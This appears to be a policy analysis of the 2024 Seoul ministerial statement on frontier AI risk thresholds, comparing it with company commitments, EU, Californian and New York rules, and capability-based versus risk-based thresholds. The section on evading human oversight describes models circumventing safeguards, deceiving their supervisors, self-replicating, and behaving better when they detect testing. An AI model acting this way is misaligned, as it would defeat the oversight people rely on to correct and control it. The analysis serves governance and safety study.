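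The result can also depend on what a model is compared with. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection compared its new model, Beam, with an existing one, Kimi K3, rather than with the internet. This is a sensible way to estimate how much releasing Beam adds to the danger. But if every developer compared its model with the previous one, each increase could look small while the total help available to a terrorist kept growing. Reflection acknowledges that the trial covered a single pathogen and involved no laboratory work, and that its results were not statistically significant.

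According to the Hindustan Times, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably produce protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. A sound protocol is part of what a novice would need, but the laboratory trial shows that someone with expert models at hand can still be far from success. The same article reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons. That standard is more cautious than the one Gupta and colleagues used, since a developer that acts when it cannot rule out meaningful help will act much sooner than one that waits for proof. The ministers' phrase "could pose severe risks" fits the more cautious standard better.

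### Evading human oversight

In paragraph 1.4 the ministers addressed a model's potential "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". They introduced three ways it might do so with the word "including", so the list is not exhaustive.

- **Safeguard circumvention** means that the model gets round restrictions its developers or users have placed on it. When a person tricks a model into answering a forbidden question, that is a different problem, which the ministers cover in 1.2 under "adversarial attacks".
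- **Manipulation and deception** would here mean misleading the people who supervise the model, for example about what it has done.
- **Autonomous replication and adaptation** means that a model copies itself to other computers and adjusts to new conditions so that it can keep running. The ministers limited this to cases "without explicit human approval or permission", so a supervised experiment would not count.

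These risks can arise without a malicious user. The ministers wanted to prevent the "misuse or misalignment" of such models, where misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

The word "propensity" appears in 1.4 but not in the weapons example. Showing what a model tends to do requires different evidence from showing what it can do. Testers can show that a model has a capability by seeing it succeed once or a few times, and they may ask for the behaviour directly and give the model as much help as they like. Showing that it lacks the capability is harder, since a better attempt might have succeeded. To measure a propensity, testers must not ask for the behaviour, because then they would only learn whether the model follows instructions. They have to watch what it does across many ordinary tasks and count how often the behaviour occurs.

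Tests can miss rare attempts to evade oversight. If a model makes no such attempt in 1,000 test runs, testers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%. If customers then ran the model a million times a day in similar conditions, it could still make up to 3,000 attempts a day. Conditions in use may also differ from those in testing, and a model that can tell it is being tested might behave better during the test than afterwards. This is much less of a concern when testers only want to know whether a model can explain a piece of chemistry.

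The ministers' phrase "without appropriate mitigations" is also harder to apply to a propensity. For the weapons example, a tester can switch off the filters and test what the model can do. But a model's tendencies come from its training, including any training meant to make it accept oversight. If that training counts as a mitigation, testers would have to study a version of the model trained without it, which nobody intends to use.

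The ministers wrote "capability *or* propensity", so either can be a source of severe risk. A model that could evade oversight but showed no inclination to would still be dangerous if someone told it to. A model that kept trying and failing would be less dangerous for now, but its next version might succeed. In W3, however, the ministers planned to define only "capabilities". Propensities could still be considered in the other half of the plan, which covers levels of risk, because a model's tendencies affect how likely harm is. A government that worked only from the wording of W3 might list what models can do and leave out what they are inclined to do.

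The ministers seem to have been less sure about the risk of models evading human oversight than about weapons assistance. They noted "the importance of gathering further empirical data" about models with highly advanced agentic capabilities, meaning those that can carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision. Paragraph 1.3, on weapons, contains no such request. The ministers did not assign anyone to collect the data, but in the same sentence they acknowledged the necessity of preventing misuse and misalignment, so they did not treat the lack of data as a reason to wait. Their example of a safeguard was "the capacity for meaningful human oversight". This is reasonable, but a model that can evade oversight would defeat it, so a developer could rely on it only after testing whether it holds against a model that tries to get round it.

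### What the ministers did not name

The countries at the Bletchley summit had named a different set of dangers six months earlier. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, they expressed special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI that could amplify disinformation.

| Risk | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Examples in the Statement, 2024 |
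|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | "biotechnology" in general | Named |
| Chemical weapons | Not named | Named |
| Loss of human control | "unintended issues of control" | Named, with three ways it could happen |
| Cyberattack | "cybersecurity" | Not named |
| Disinformation | Named | Not named |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Not named | Not named |
| Help to governments' weapons programmes | No limit on who might misuse AI | Outside the weapons example |
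| AI that automates AI research | Not named | Not named |

The Seoul examples are fewer than Bletchley's but more exact. A test for help with biological weapons is at least conceivable, but nobody could test a model for "biotechnology", which is a whole field. Manipulation in 1.4 refers to models deceiving their overseers, not to propaganda aimed at the public, so it does not replace Bletchley's concern about disinformation.

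The omission of cyberattacks is the hardest to explain, because the Bletchley Declaration had named cybersecurity as a concern. The danger has since grown. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyber capability in the company's own framework. The omission of nuclear weapons is also odd, because Resolution 1540 covers them along with chemical and biological weapons. The ministers gave no reason, but they may have thought that a terrorist's main obstacle is getting nuclear material, which a chatbot can do little to help with. They may have left out states for diplomatic reasons. AI that automates AI research, also omitted, does not directly cause the kind of harm in the other examples, but it could bring dangerous capabilities sooner than governments expect.

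These omissions don't mean that the ministers considered any of the risks acceptable. In 1.1 they called for protection against "the full spectrum of AI risks", and W3 covers any capability that could pose severe risks, so a government could have proposed a threshold for cyberattack without departing from the text. It would also have had grounds to propose one for radiological weapons, the only kind for which Gupta and colleagues found that a model's help passed their test.

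## Who sets the thresholds: governments, developers or both

After the AI Seoul Summit, a government proposing a threshold for cyberattacks or radiological weapons would have found companies setting their own. Ministers and companies each treated the other as an adviser, and neither said whose threshold would prevail if they set different ones.

### Two texts with opposite roles

In 1.2 and W3, governments identify the thresholds, with the private sector, civil society and academia as partners. Neither sentence gives frontier developers a special role. They count as part of "the private sector", which also includes banks and insurers.

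In 1.5, the ministers acknowledged the importance of "constructive dialogue" with developers and reaffirmed developers' "particular responsibility" for the safety of their systems. A responsibility for safety is normally a duty and doesn't include the authority to decide what counts as safe, so the passage need not be read as leaving the decision on thresholds to developers. The owner of a chemical plant, for example, is responsible for running it safely, but the government decides how much the plant may discharge into the river.

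The companies reversed these roles in paragraph II of their commitments, which AGORA reproduces. They promised to "set out thresholds" and wrote that these should be defined "with input from trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". They did not say who decides which actors are trusted or when it is appropriate to ask a government, so in practice each company decides. In paragraph VIII they promised to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their risks and the adequacy of their safety frameworks, so a company could keep this promise by explaining that no government took part.

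The companies defined a home government as the government of the country where a company has its headquarters, which excludes most of the governments that joined the Statement. The 16 companies come from six countries, and China, one of the six, did not join the Statement, so only five of the 27 signatory countries could expect a company to consult them as a home government. The UK, which co-hosted the summit, would be a sixth only if Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to an American company, counted as British. A company could still choose to treat the British or Kenyan government as a trusted actor. Under W3, by contrast, Kenya has the same standing as the United States.

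Government and company thresholds can differ without conflicting. Suppose a government considers the risk severe once a model can take a novice through half the steps of making a toxin, and a company considers it intolerable only if the model still does so with its safeguards on. The government's threshold marks where safeguards become necessary, and the company's marks where they have failed. The two would conflict if the company thought that a model over the government's threshold needed no safeguards. Neither document has a rule for that case. Both are voluntary, so the company could carry on unless the government legislated to enforce its own threshold.

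Some researchers see more rivalry between the ministers' pledge and the companies' commitments. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, says the ministers' pledge signals governments' "regulatory appetite to challenge self-imposed, 'voluntary' limits". This is partly right, because governments content with the companies' thresholds would have had little reason to plan their own a day later. But "challenge" is too strong for a text in which the ministers asked for constructive dialogue and named the private sector first among their partners. The British and Korean governments had also announced the companies' commitments themselves. The paper adds that both pledges require reporting on how outsiders take part, but only the companies promised that.

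A milder version of the Berkeley reading is better supported, namely that governments wanted to keep the option of setting thresholds themselves. Some supporters of the company commitments expected governments to keep that option. In the UK government's release of 21 May, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, said that the voluntary commitment would "obviously" need other regulatory measures alongside it. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said it helped lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation".

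### Why developers might lead

Developers know their models best. They can test a model while it is still in training, see how customers use it, and repeat a test the day after they change something. A minister without that knowledge could put a threshold in the wrong place, for example on a capability that turns out to be harmless. When the companies made their commitments, Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto said the public and government leaders lacked the visibility to assess and mitigate the risks. She hoped the commitments would lead to effective regulation.

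Developers can also correct a threshold quickly, perhaps in a week, whereas a legislature might need years. The companies reserved the right to change their approaches as the science develops, provided they publish their reasons. Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, welcomed this emphasis on refining approaches alongside the science.

These are good reasons to consult developers, but they don't show that developers should make the final decision. Developers also lack some of the knowledge that decision requires. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know about capabilities and usage, while regulators have intelligence about society's weak points and about the number, abilities and motives of malicious actors. Even if a company finds out that its model would help someone make a nerve agent, it can't easily find out how many people are trying to make one.

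Governments can also narrow the gap in expertise, which is partly a matter of budgets and hiring rules. In a statement that appears with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's code on AI safety cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which recruited staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by paying more and hiring faster than government usually does. They thought the European Commission had too few people with this expertise and wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

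The conflict of interest is harder to fix. Koessler and colleagues note that a company that has spent a great deal on a model has a strong incentive to argue afterwards that the risk was acceptable. Setting a threshold in advance makes this argument more difficult, but it also gives the company a reason to produce a low risk estimate that keeps the model below it. Competition adds to the pressure, because if each developer judges its own model against what rivals are about to release, each can behave recklessly in the expectation that the others will.

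### Why governments might decide

Even a developer with perfect knowledge and no conflict of interest could not work out from test results how much risk the public should bear. That decision requires weighing possible deaths against scientific advances, and judging how much the cost of precautions should count and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. Many victims of an attack with a biological weapon would never have used the model or agreed to the risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore call regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds". They add that companies already make these judgements implicitly every time they release a model.

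Experience in other industries supports the view that acceptable risk is a judgement. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people. In that survey, the British authority accepts one such accident in a million years for the transport of dangerous substances. The Swiss authority accepts one in 100 billion years for fixed installations and tunnels, which is 100,000 times stricter. The activities differ, so the gap does not reflect national attitudes to risk alone, but neither authority could determine the right figure from engineering data alone.

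Raman and colleagues make the related point that damage to infrastructure that a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic in a poorer one. This supports the ministers' approach, which gives Rwanda and Nigeria a part in identifying thresholds, over the companies' promise, which names only their home governments among those to be consulted.

However, governments often make these judgements with less deliberation than the argument from legitimacy suggests. Most of the regulators that Koessler and colleagues looked at appeared to have copied thresholds from other industries or countries, and few had systematically weighed costs against benefits. A threshold copied from aviation may reflect little public debate about AI. A government that wants its companies to win a technological race, or wants to use their models in its armed forces, may be no more cautious than the companies.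 Checking compliance with a risk limit also takes a lot of expertise, because the regulator has to judge whether each company's estimate is sound.

A government could meet part of this objection by setting only the amount of risk it will accept and letting companies choose how to stay below it. Companies could then use their technical knowledge without deciding what the public should tolerate. The regulator would still need to check their risk estimates, perhaps by requiring outside assessors. This division makes sense in principle, but if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it may be unclear whether a particular model exceeds the limit, even if the limit is legitimate.

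### Why several parties might decide together

Raman and colleagues don't want to leave the thresholds to industry, and they cite a 2024 survey in which most AI experts wanted third parties to set them. They don't want governments to work alone either. In their scheme, researchers and civil society assess how severe the wider harms to society could be, governments decide what severity society will accept, and developers keep their models within that limit. Developers also have to show that a model is safe before they release it, and governments need enough expertise to check developers' claims.

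Setting thresholds jointly brings together knowledge that no single party has, including expertise in national security, environmental science and human rights. It also makes it harder for a company to hide a convenient assumption, or for a government to favour its national champion, because people with different interests examine the same evidence.

The group's own work shows how wider discussion can change a definition of intolerable risk. Raman and colleagues held a roundtable in Berkeley in November 2024 and an online workshop in December, with participants from universities, industry, civil society and government. Their November draft defined intolerable risk by the capabilities that malicious people could exploit. By February 2025 the group's list of risks also included discrimination, toxic content and socioeconomic disruption. Someone who thinks the draft neglected harms that AI already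 causes will see this as an improvement. But a longer list is harder to turn into thresholds, because it is much easier to specify what a model must be able to do to help with a nerve agent than the point at which it has disrupted an economy.

Shared decisions can also leave nobody accountable. If a threshold turns out to be too high, the government can say it followed the experts, and the experts can say the companies gave them poor data. Companies may also dominate the discussion, since they can afford to send people to every meeting and hold the data that everyone else needs. If the participants cannot agree, someone still needs the authority to decide. Raman and colleagues in effect give regulators that authority over how much harm is acceptable, so their scheme is closer to a government decision with wide consultation than to a joint decision.

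### An international answer

The ministers left open whether each country would have its own thresholds. Before the French summit, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, recommended common ones in its *AI risk thresholds*, mainly because AI's effects cross borders. If one country allows a dangerous model, a strict threshold in a neighbouring country does little to protect people there. A company could also choose to work where the rules are loosest.

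CFG wanted the countries at the summit to start with rough thresholds and revise them at later summits. It suggested three capabilities that could serve as thresholds immediately, along with a limit on the computation used in training. The capabilities were a model's ability to help synthesise biological material, to replicate itself, and to alter and improve its own code. CFG noted that experts in radiology and food safety also set interim limits by consensus when data are scarce. National regulators would apply the international standards in their own way, as they do with guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency. A country could accept another's finding that a model was low-risk, so developers would not need separate approval in every market.

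Developers have some reason to like a common threshold, because one standard is cheaper to meet than 28. Getting governments to agree on it is difficult. CFG says that many high-risk industries have international thresholds that national regulators adopt, but governments can remain far apart even on familiar dangers, as the British and Swiss limits show. A common threshold might also be only as strict as the least cautious government would accept. CFG's proposal avoids some of these problems by starting with capabilities, since countries could agree to examine any model that can copy itself before they agreed on how many deaths would be tolerable. In the British release of 21 May, Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, made the less ambitious request that thresholds be "interoperable", though not necessarily identical.

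### What the EU leaves to developers

Since the Seoul summit, legislators in Europe and the United States have had to divide the work of setting thresholds between governments and developers. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and mitigate that risk, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers them a voluntary way to show that they comply. The code's chapter on safety and security leaves the thresholds to developers, although independent experts drafted it over nine months with comments from developers, civil society and other specialists.

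European authorities decide which models are covered and which risks a developer must always examine. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capability; and harmful manipulation. The list includes both of the ministers' examples and adds cyberattack.

For each of these risks, the developer must define "systemic risk tiers", which are levels of increasing danger. Under Measure 4.1, the tiers must be measurable and refer to what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. For biological weapons, a developer might put the first tier at explaining published methods and the next at correcting a novice's laboratory mistakes. The developer must then explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, justify that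 approach, and leave a safety margin for errors in testing and for safeguards that fail. The Code does not set a numerical limit for acceptable risk or provide a standard set of tiers.

CSET considers it critical that developers choose their criteria in advance, so that they cannot adjust their tolerance when a release is at stake. Choosing in advance only partly prevents this, because Measure 1.3 lets a developer update its framework if it records what it changed and why. Under Measure 1.4, it must give the EU's AI Office the unredacted new version within five business days of confirming it. A company could therefore still loosen a threshold shortly before a release, but it would have to report the change to the AI Office.

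The public sees much less. According to CSET, developers must publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only when a model could pose more risk than those already on the European market, and only as far as is needed to assess or mitigate the risk. Like the companies' "if at all" wording in Seoul, the Code does not require developers to give governments or other outsiders any influence over their decisions to proceed. A developer must only describe "whether and, if so, by what process" they have such influence.

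European regulators do not set the thresholds, but they can object to those a developer has set. Before releasing a model, the developer must send the AI Office a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable. CSET describes a "presumption of conformity" for companies that follow the Code, but under the Code itself, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The Commission's enforcement powers, which Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* dates from 2 August 2026, include demanding information, getting access to models and ordering recalls.

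Nine of the 16 Seoul companies have signed the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, though xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta said it would not sign. The EU AI Act still applies to any company that offers a covered model in the EU, so those that don't sign the code must show compliance by other means.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to set thresholds but lets them decide what those thresholds are. Its fullest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must write, publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess the thresholds they use to tell whether a model's capabilities could pose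 a catastrophic risk.

Unlike the ministers in Seoul, Californian lawmakers put a number on the harm. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and a model evading its developer's control. The definition specifies how severe the harm must be but gives no probability, so two developers could both follow the law and disagree widely about how likely such an incident must be before their thresholds apply.

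California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. A developer therefore faces much less legal risk if it sets a threshold too high and respects it than if it sets a cautious one and fails to respect it, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Publication partly offsets this incentive, because researchers and journalists can compare companies' thresholds. Developers must also describe how they incorporate national and international standards, so a threshold that governments agreed under W3 could enter Californian law that way without new legislation.

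New York came closer to setting its own threshold. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Developers would have first judged for themselves whether a risk was unreasonable, but the state could have disputed their judgement in court. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that removed the ban and brought the bill close to SB 53. From 1 January 2027, large developers in New York will have to publish and follow frameworks containing thresholds they choose themselves.

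## Thresholds as capability levels and as levels of risk

The laws in California and New York let developers decide what their thresholds measure, and the ministers in Seoul likewise did not decide what governments' thresholds should measure. The first task in W3 concerns "the level of risk", and the second concerns capabilities. The UK government combined the two in one sentence of its closing press release, saying that countries would develop "shared risk thresholds", "including agreeing when model capabilities could pose 'severe risks'".

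### The case for capabilities

The ministers referred to capabilities repeatedly and used "level of risk" only once. Both their examples of severe risk, help with weapons and evasion of human oversight, begin with something a model can do. In 1.3 they described "defining and measuring" capabilities as a way of assessing risk. Their condition "without appropriate mitigations" is also easy to apply to a capability, because a tester can switch off a model's filters and see what the model does.

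Capabilities also have the practical advantage that developers can test them before releasing a model. To find out whether a model can correct a novice's mistakes in a virus laboratory, for example, a government could give it a hundred descriptions of failed experiments, ask specialists to mark the answers, and have another team repeat the test. This does not require an estimate of how many terrorists there are. Koessler and colleagues consider the results of such tests "significantly less uncertain" than estimates of risk.

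The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, takes a similar view. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes capability thresholds as "an effective compromise" between risk thresholds, which are hard to apply, and limits on training computation, which are easy to apply but only loosely related to danger. Developers have an obvious interest in a measure they can test themselves, but a government with its own testers would gain the same advantages.

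Test results still need interpretation, even when a threshold is defined only by capability. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability describes only what a model can do. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra's results in preliminary tests were strong enough that the company could not "rule out" this level. One round of testing shows the least a model can do, since better tools or prompts might bring out more. A capability threshold therefore needs a rule for doubtful cases.

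### How developers' frameworks have changed

When Koessler and colleagues wrote in June 2024, three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had published frameworks with capability thresholds, so the ministers could see that the approach was workable. By February 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum, capability thresholds were the most common kind of threshold in developers' frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares 12 companies' policies, also found that most set dangerous capability thresholds and tested models against them.

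Anthropic's early policy, for example, defined levels of capability and the mitigations that each would require, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model if the model's capabilities were far enough below the next threshold, or if they had passed it and Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place.

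Anthropic replaced this approach in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, consists mainly of a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and "Risk Reports", and the old safety levels appear in an appendix of notes. AiNews' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports* says the company had become less certain about when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. This is a problem for the capability reading, whose main attraction is that people can tell when a model has crossed a threshold.

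OpenAI has kept the capability thresholds in its Preparedness Framework but simplified them. The first version had four levels, from Low to Critical, and the second kept only High and Critical, as the commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* notes. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is now rewriting the framework because its models are approaching or reaching the critical thresholds.

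OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under California's law and the EU's code. It uses the term "risk tiers", but most of the tiers describe capabilities. For chemical and biological threats, a model enters the second tier when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date keeps the baseline from rising with every new model. OpenAI also estimates the probability and severity of harm for most of its risk categories, and decides on release based on the risk that remains after safeguards. But none of the tiers includes a probability, so outsiders cannot tell from them how much risk the company will accept.

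### The same capability in different hands

The main objection to capability thresholds is that the same capability can carry very different risks depending on how the developer releases the model. The developer of a model that can explain how to grow a dangerous virus might offer it to 200 vetted vaccine researchers and monitor their accounts, put it in a free app with filters, or publish the weights for anyone to download. The model would get the same score on a biology test in all three cases, but only in the last could a terrorist use it without safeguards or monitoring.

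The number of malicious users and society's defences also affect the risk, and both can change after a model is released. For example, if laboratories that sell synthetic DNA start to screen their customers, the model becomes less dangerous even though its capabilities have not changed. Jackson and colleagues therefore describe capabilities as sources of risk rather than as risks in themselves.

A single capability threshold will then not suit every case. If governments set it low enough to make open publication safe, it will burden the vaccine researchers for little benefit, but a threshold that suits the researchers will be too lax for a model that anyone can download. Raman and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold for models with open weights, perhaps halfway to the level of a human expert, because a developer cannot withdraw such a model after release. This is sensible, but it gives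 the same capability two thresholds depending on who can get the model, which is already a judgement about risk.

Thresholds for different capabilities may also unintentionally allow different levels of risk. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm, and gave less thought to how likely this was. Such a company could end up with a biological threshold that corresponds to a one-in-a-million chance of disaster and a cyber threshold that corresponds to one in a hundred. It would then spend too much on reducing one risk and too little on reducing the other.

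Supporters of capability thresholds can reply that crossing a threshold only prompts the developer to look at access, safeguards and users before deciding what to do. This reply works when a threshold is too strict, because the result is only an unnecessary investigation. It does not help with a model that stays below the threshold but causes great harm because it reaches so many people, or such dangerous ones.

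Choosing a capability threshold also requires some view of risk. A government that sets the threshold at a model's ability to help novices, rather than experts, must think that novices are numerous or dangerous enough to matter. Raman and colleagues write that capability tests "encode risk tolerances in more implicit ways".

Meta has tried to build more of the context into the threshold, using what the Frontier Model Forum calls an outcome-based threshold. The developer chooses an outcome it wants to prevent, writes scenarios in which someone uses a model to cause it, and tests whether the model could "uniquely enable" any of them. This approach focuses on the harm without requiring the developer to estimate its probability. But the word "uniquely" is a weak point, because a developer could argue that its model is acceptable whenever a rival's model already offers the same help.

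### The case for levels of risk

The ministers' wording also supports the risk reading. In 1.2 and in the first task of W3, "severe" describes risk, not capability. Most of the criteria in 1.2 are not capabilities. Reach, for instance, concerns how many people a model affects, which testing the model alone could not show. If the ministers had wanted only a list of dangerous capabilities, the second task would have been enough.

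A level of risk combines probability and severity. A one-in-ten chance of ten deaths and a one-in-10,000 chance of 10,000 deaths both come to one expected death, but many people would find the second more worrying. Regulators therefore often set several limits, with a lower permitted probability for accidents that kill more people.

A simple example is the American aviation standard of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that prevent safe flight and landing. If a type of aircraft flew ten million hours a year and failed at exactly this rate, it would have such a failure about once a century. Manufacturers can choose any design, including the number of engines and the thickness of the wings, as long as they show that it meets the standard.

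Koessler and colleagues call risk thresholds "more principled" than capability thresholds because they concern the harm people want to avoid. Regulators could measure every danger in the same unit, such as expected deaths per year, and so hold biological and cyber risks to the same standard. They could also do this by comparing risk estimates, without any threshold. Developers would be free to look for cheaper or better safeguards, and regulators would not have to rewrite the threshold each time the technology changed.

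Risk thresholds can define a middle band between acceptable and unacceptable risk. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Many industries have a similar middle band, in which operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Governments could do the same for AI, requiring more safeguards as the estimated risk rises. They would still need at least one number to define what the ministers called "severe" risk, but safeguards would not depend on that definition alone.

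### Estimating risk without a record of accidents

Thresholds set as levels of risk depend on estimates of that risk, which are very hard to make for frontier AI. Aviation regulators have records of past failures and understand most of the ways an aircraft can fail. AI developers have few incidents to learn from, and the catastrophes that most concern them have not happened. Their models also serve many purposes and change every few months. Raman and colleagues think that estimates of likelihood may yield only "a very broad plausible range", whereas a threshold needs a clear line. If a government's limit were one in 10,000 and its experts' estimates ran from one in a million to one in a hundred, the government could not tell whether the risk exceeded the limit.

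The same difficulty came up in February 2025, when the UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD held a session on thresholds at the French summit. The participants included AI developers and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. According to the OECD's *Insights from the AI Action Summit*, some of them objected that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

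The history of nuclear safety gives this reply some support. Jackson and colleagues describe the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, as the first large-scale use of two methods for estimating the chance of a catastrophe in a complex system. Fault tree analysis starts with an accident, such as damage to the reactor core, and works back to the combinations of failed parts and human errors that could cause it. Event tree analysis starts with a single failure, such as a loss of coolant, and traces what happens next, depending on whether each safety system works. Analysts could estimate the probability of each small event and combine the estimates, so they didn't need a long record of reactor disasters.

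Risk is harder to estimate for AI than for a nuclear reactor. A reactor has known parts, and engineers can test a valve many times to find out how often it sticks. Nobody can divide a language model into parts with known failure rates, and the worst misuse depends on the decisions of people, such as terrorists, who would look for ways around the safety system. Experts have made structured estimates about terrorism, so estimating this risk may still be possible. The nuclear example shows that governments can start estimating risk without a record of accidents, but not that their first estimates for AI would be good enough to decide whether a company may release a model.

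### From a level of risk to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose to use both kinds of threshold, with the level of risk as the reason for the line and a capability as the means of checking it. Their procedure has four steps:

1. **Define the acceptable risk.** A government or company decides which harms count, over what period and where, and how much added risk it will accept.
2. **Build a risk model.** This is a map of the routes from a model's capabilities to the harm, including what attackers and defenders would do. Since no one can map every route, developers can begin with a few important ones.
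3. **Find the capability at which the risk becomes too high.** That becomes the capability threshold. The same map helps to identify safeguards that would bring the risk back down.
4. **Decide mainly on the capability threshold.** Developers test for the capability and add the safeguards if a model has it. Estimates of risk remain one consideration among several.

Seemingly minor choices in the first step can change the result. American regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers in a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced these with a combined limit of one in 10,000, which is close to the sum of the three. A limit of one in 10,000 for each danger separately would have been more than three times as lax as the old limits. Similarly, the same numerical AI threshold would be laxer if it covered only "biological attacks" than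 if it covered "all attacks".

Koessler and colleagues also advise measuring the risk that a model adds when the danger already exists. They advise stating that increase in absolute terms, because a 5% increase in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more deaths than a 5% increase in deaths from shark attacks. It is less clear whether a developer should compare its model with a world without AI, with the models its rivals have already released, or with those it expects them to release soon.

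Some invented figures show how the middle steps could work. Suppose a government decides that a model may add at most one in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Suppose also that 20 people a year would try to carry out such an attack using the model, and that each would have a one-in-100,000 chance of success without it. Without the model, the chance that any of them succeeds would be about 0.02% a year, and the government's limit allows this to rise to 0.12%. Each person's chance could then be about six in 100,000, so the capability threshold is the level of help that makes an attacker six times as likely to succeed.

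Koessler and colleagues do not want a strict rule at either stage. A company might keep a capability threshold that looks too lax given the risk estimates, if the capability has great benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. This is a weakness, because a company that wants to release a model can usually find benefits to cite and reasons to doubt the estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest protections, such as a duty to notify the board or a regulator when the estimated risk is over the limit, and perhaps a right for the regulator to veto the release. They would give risk estimates more weight if they became more reliable.

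The proposal fits W3 well because it uses both of the ministers' tasks, in the order they gave them. American nuclear regulators already use risk thresholds in a similar way, to help decide which safety measures to require of power plants in general. But the ministers did not write that the list of capabilities should follow from the level of risk. A government could have drawn up the two separately, and then found that a capability on its list posed less risk than its threshold allowed.

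### What still prevents the derivation

Two years after Koessler and colleagues made their proposal, translating levels of risk into levels of capability was still the hardest part. Jackson and colleagues describe the obstacles in a 2026 paper that draws on a workshop with 22 experts. Several of the paper's authors helped develop the two methods it compares, so they have little reason to exaggerate the difficulties. One method breaks an attack into steps and estimates how much AI changes the chance of success at each step. The other links the factors behind an attack in a network of probabilities and calculates the chance that the threat crosses a threshold.

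Both methods require turning a test result into a probability, and existing tests are poorly suited to this. Most of them compare models under controlled conditions. A score of 80% on a set of biology questions doesn't show how much the model raises a real attacker's chance of success, so experts have to guess. Few people know both the weapons and the AI well enough to guess usefully. Some researchers have asked language models to stand in for the experts, which is cheap but somewhat circular when language models are what is being assessed.

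The steps of an attack also depend on one another. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the whole attack has about a 3% chance of success. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance is 50%. Capabilities tend to go together, since a model good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Yet most current risk models assume independence, partly because accounting for dependence is so laborious. Five quantities have ten pairs to consider, and ten quantities have 45.

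Any risk model covers only the scenarios that its makers thought of, so its estimate of total risk is probably too low. Participants in the workshop suggested that many current methods in effect give a lower bound. A lower bound can show that an AI model is over a threshold, but a government that wants to declare the model safe needs an upper bound to show that it is under the threshold.

Nobody can check the results against past events either, as an insurer can with a flood model, because the AI catastrophes in question have not happened. The results can also change a lot with the assumptions. In the invented example above, if 200 people a year tried to carry out an attack instead of 20, the model would be allowed to make each of them at most 1.5 times as likely to succeed, rather than six times. A developer has almost no way of knowing which number of attackers is right. The baseline, which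 is how well attackers would do without AI, is also getting harder to measure as they come to use AI routinely.

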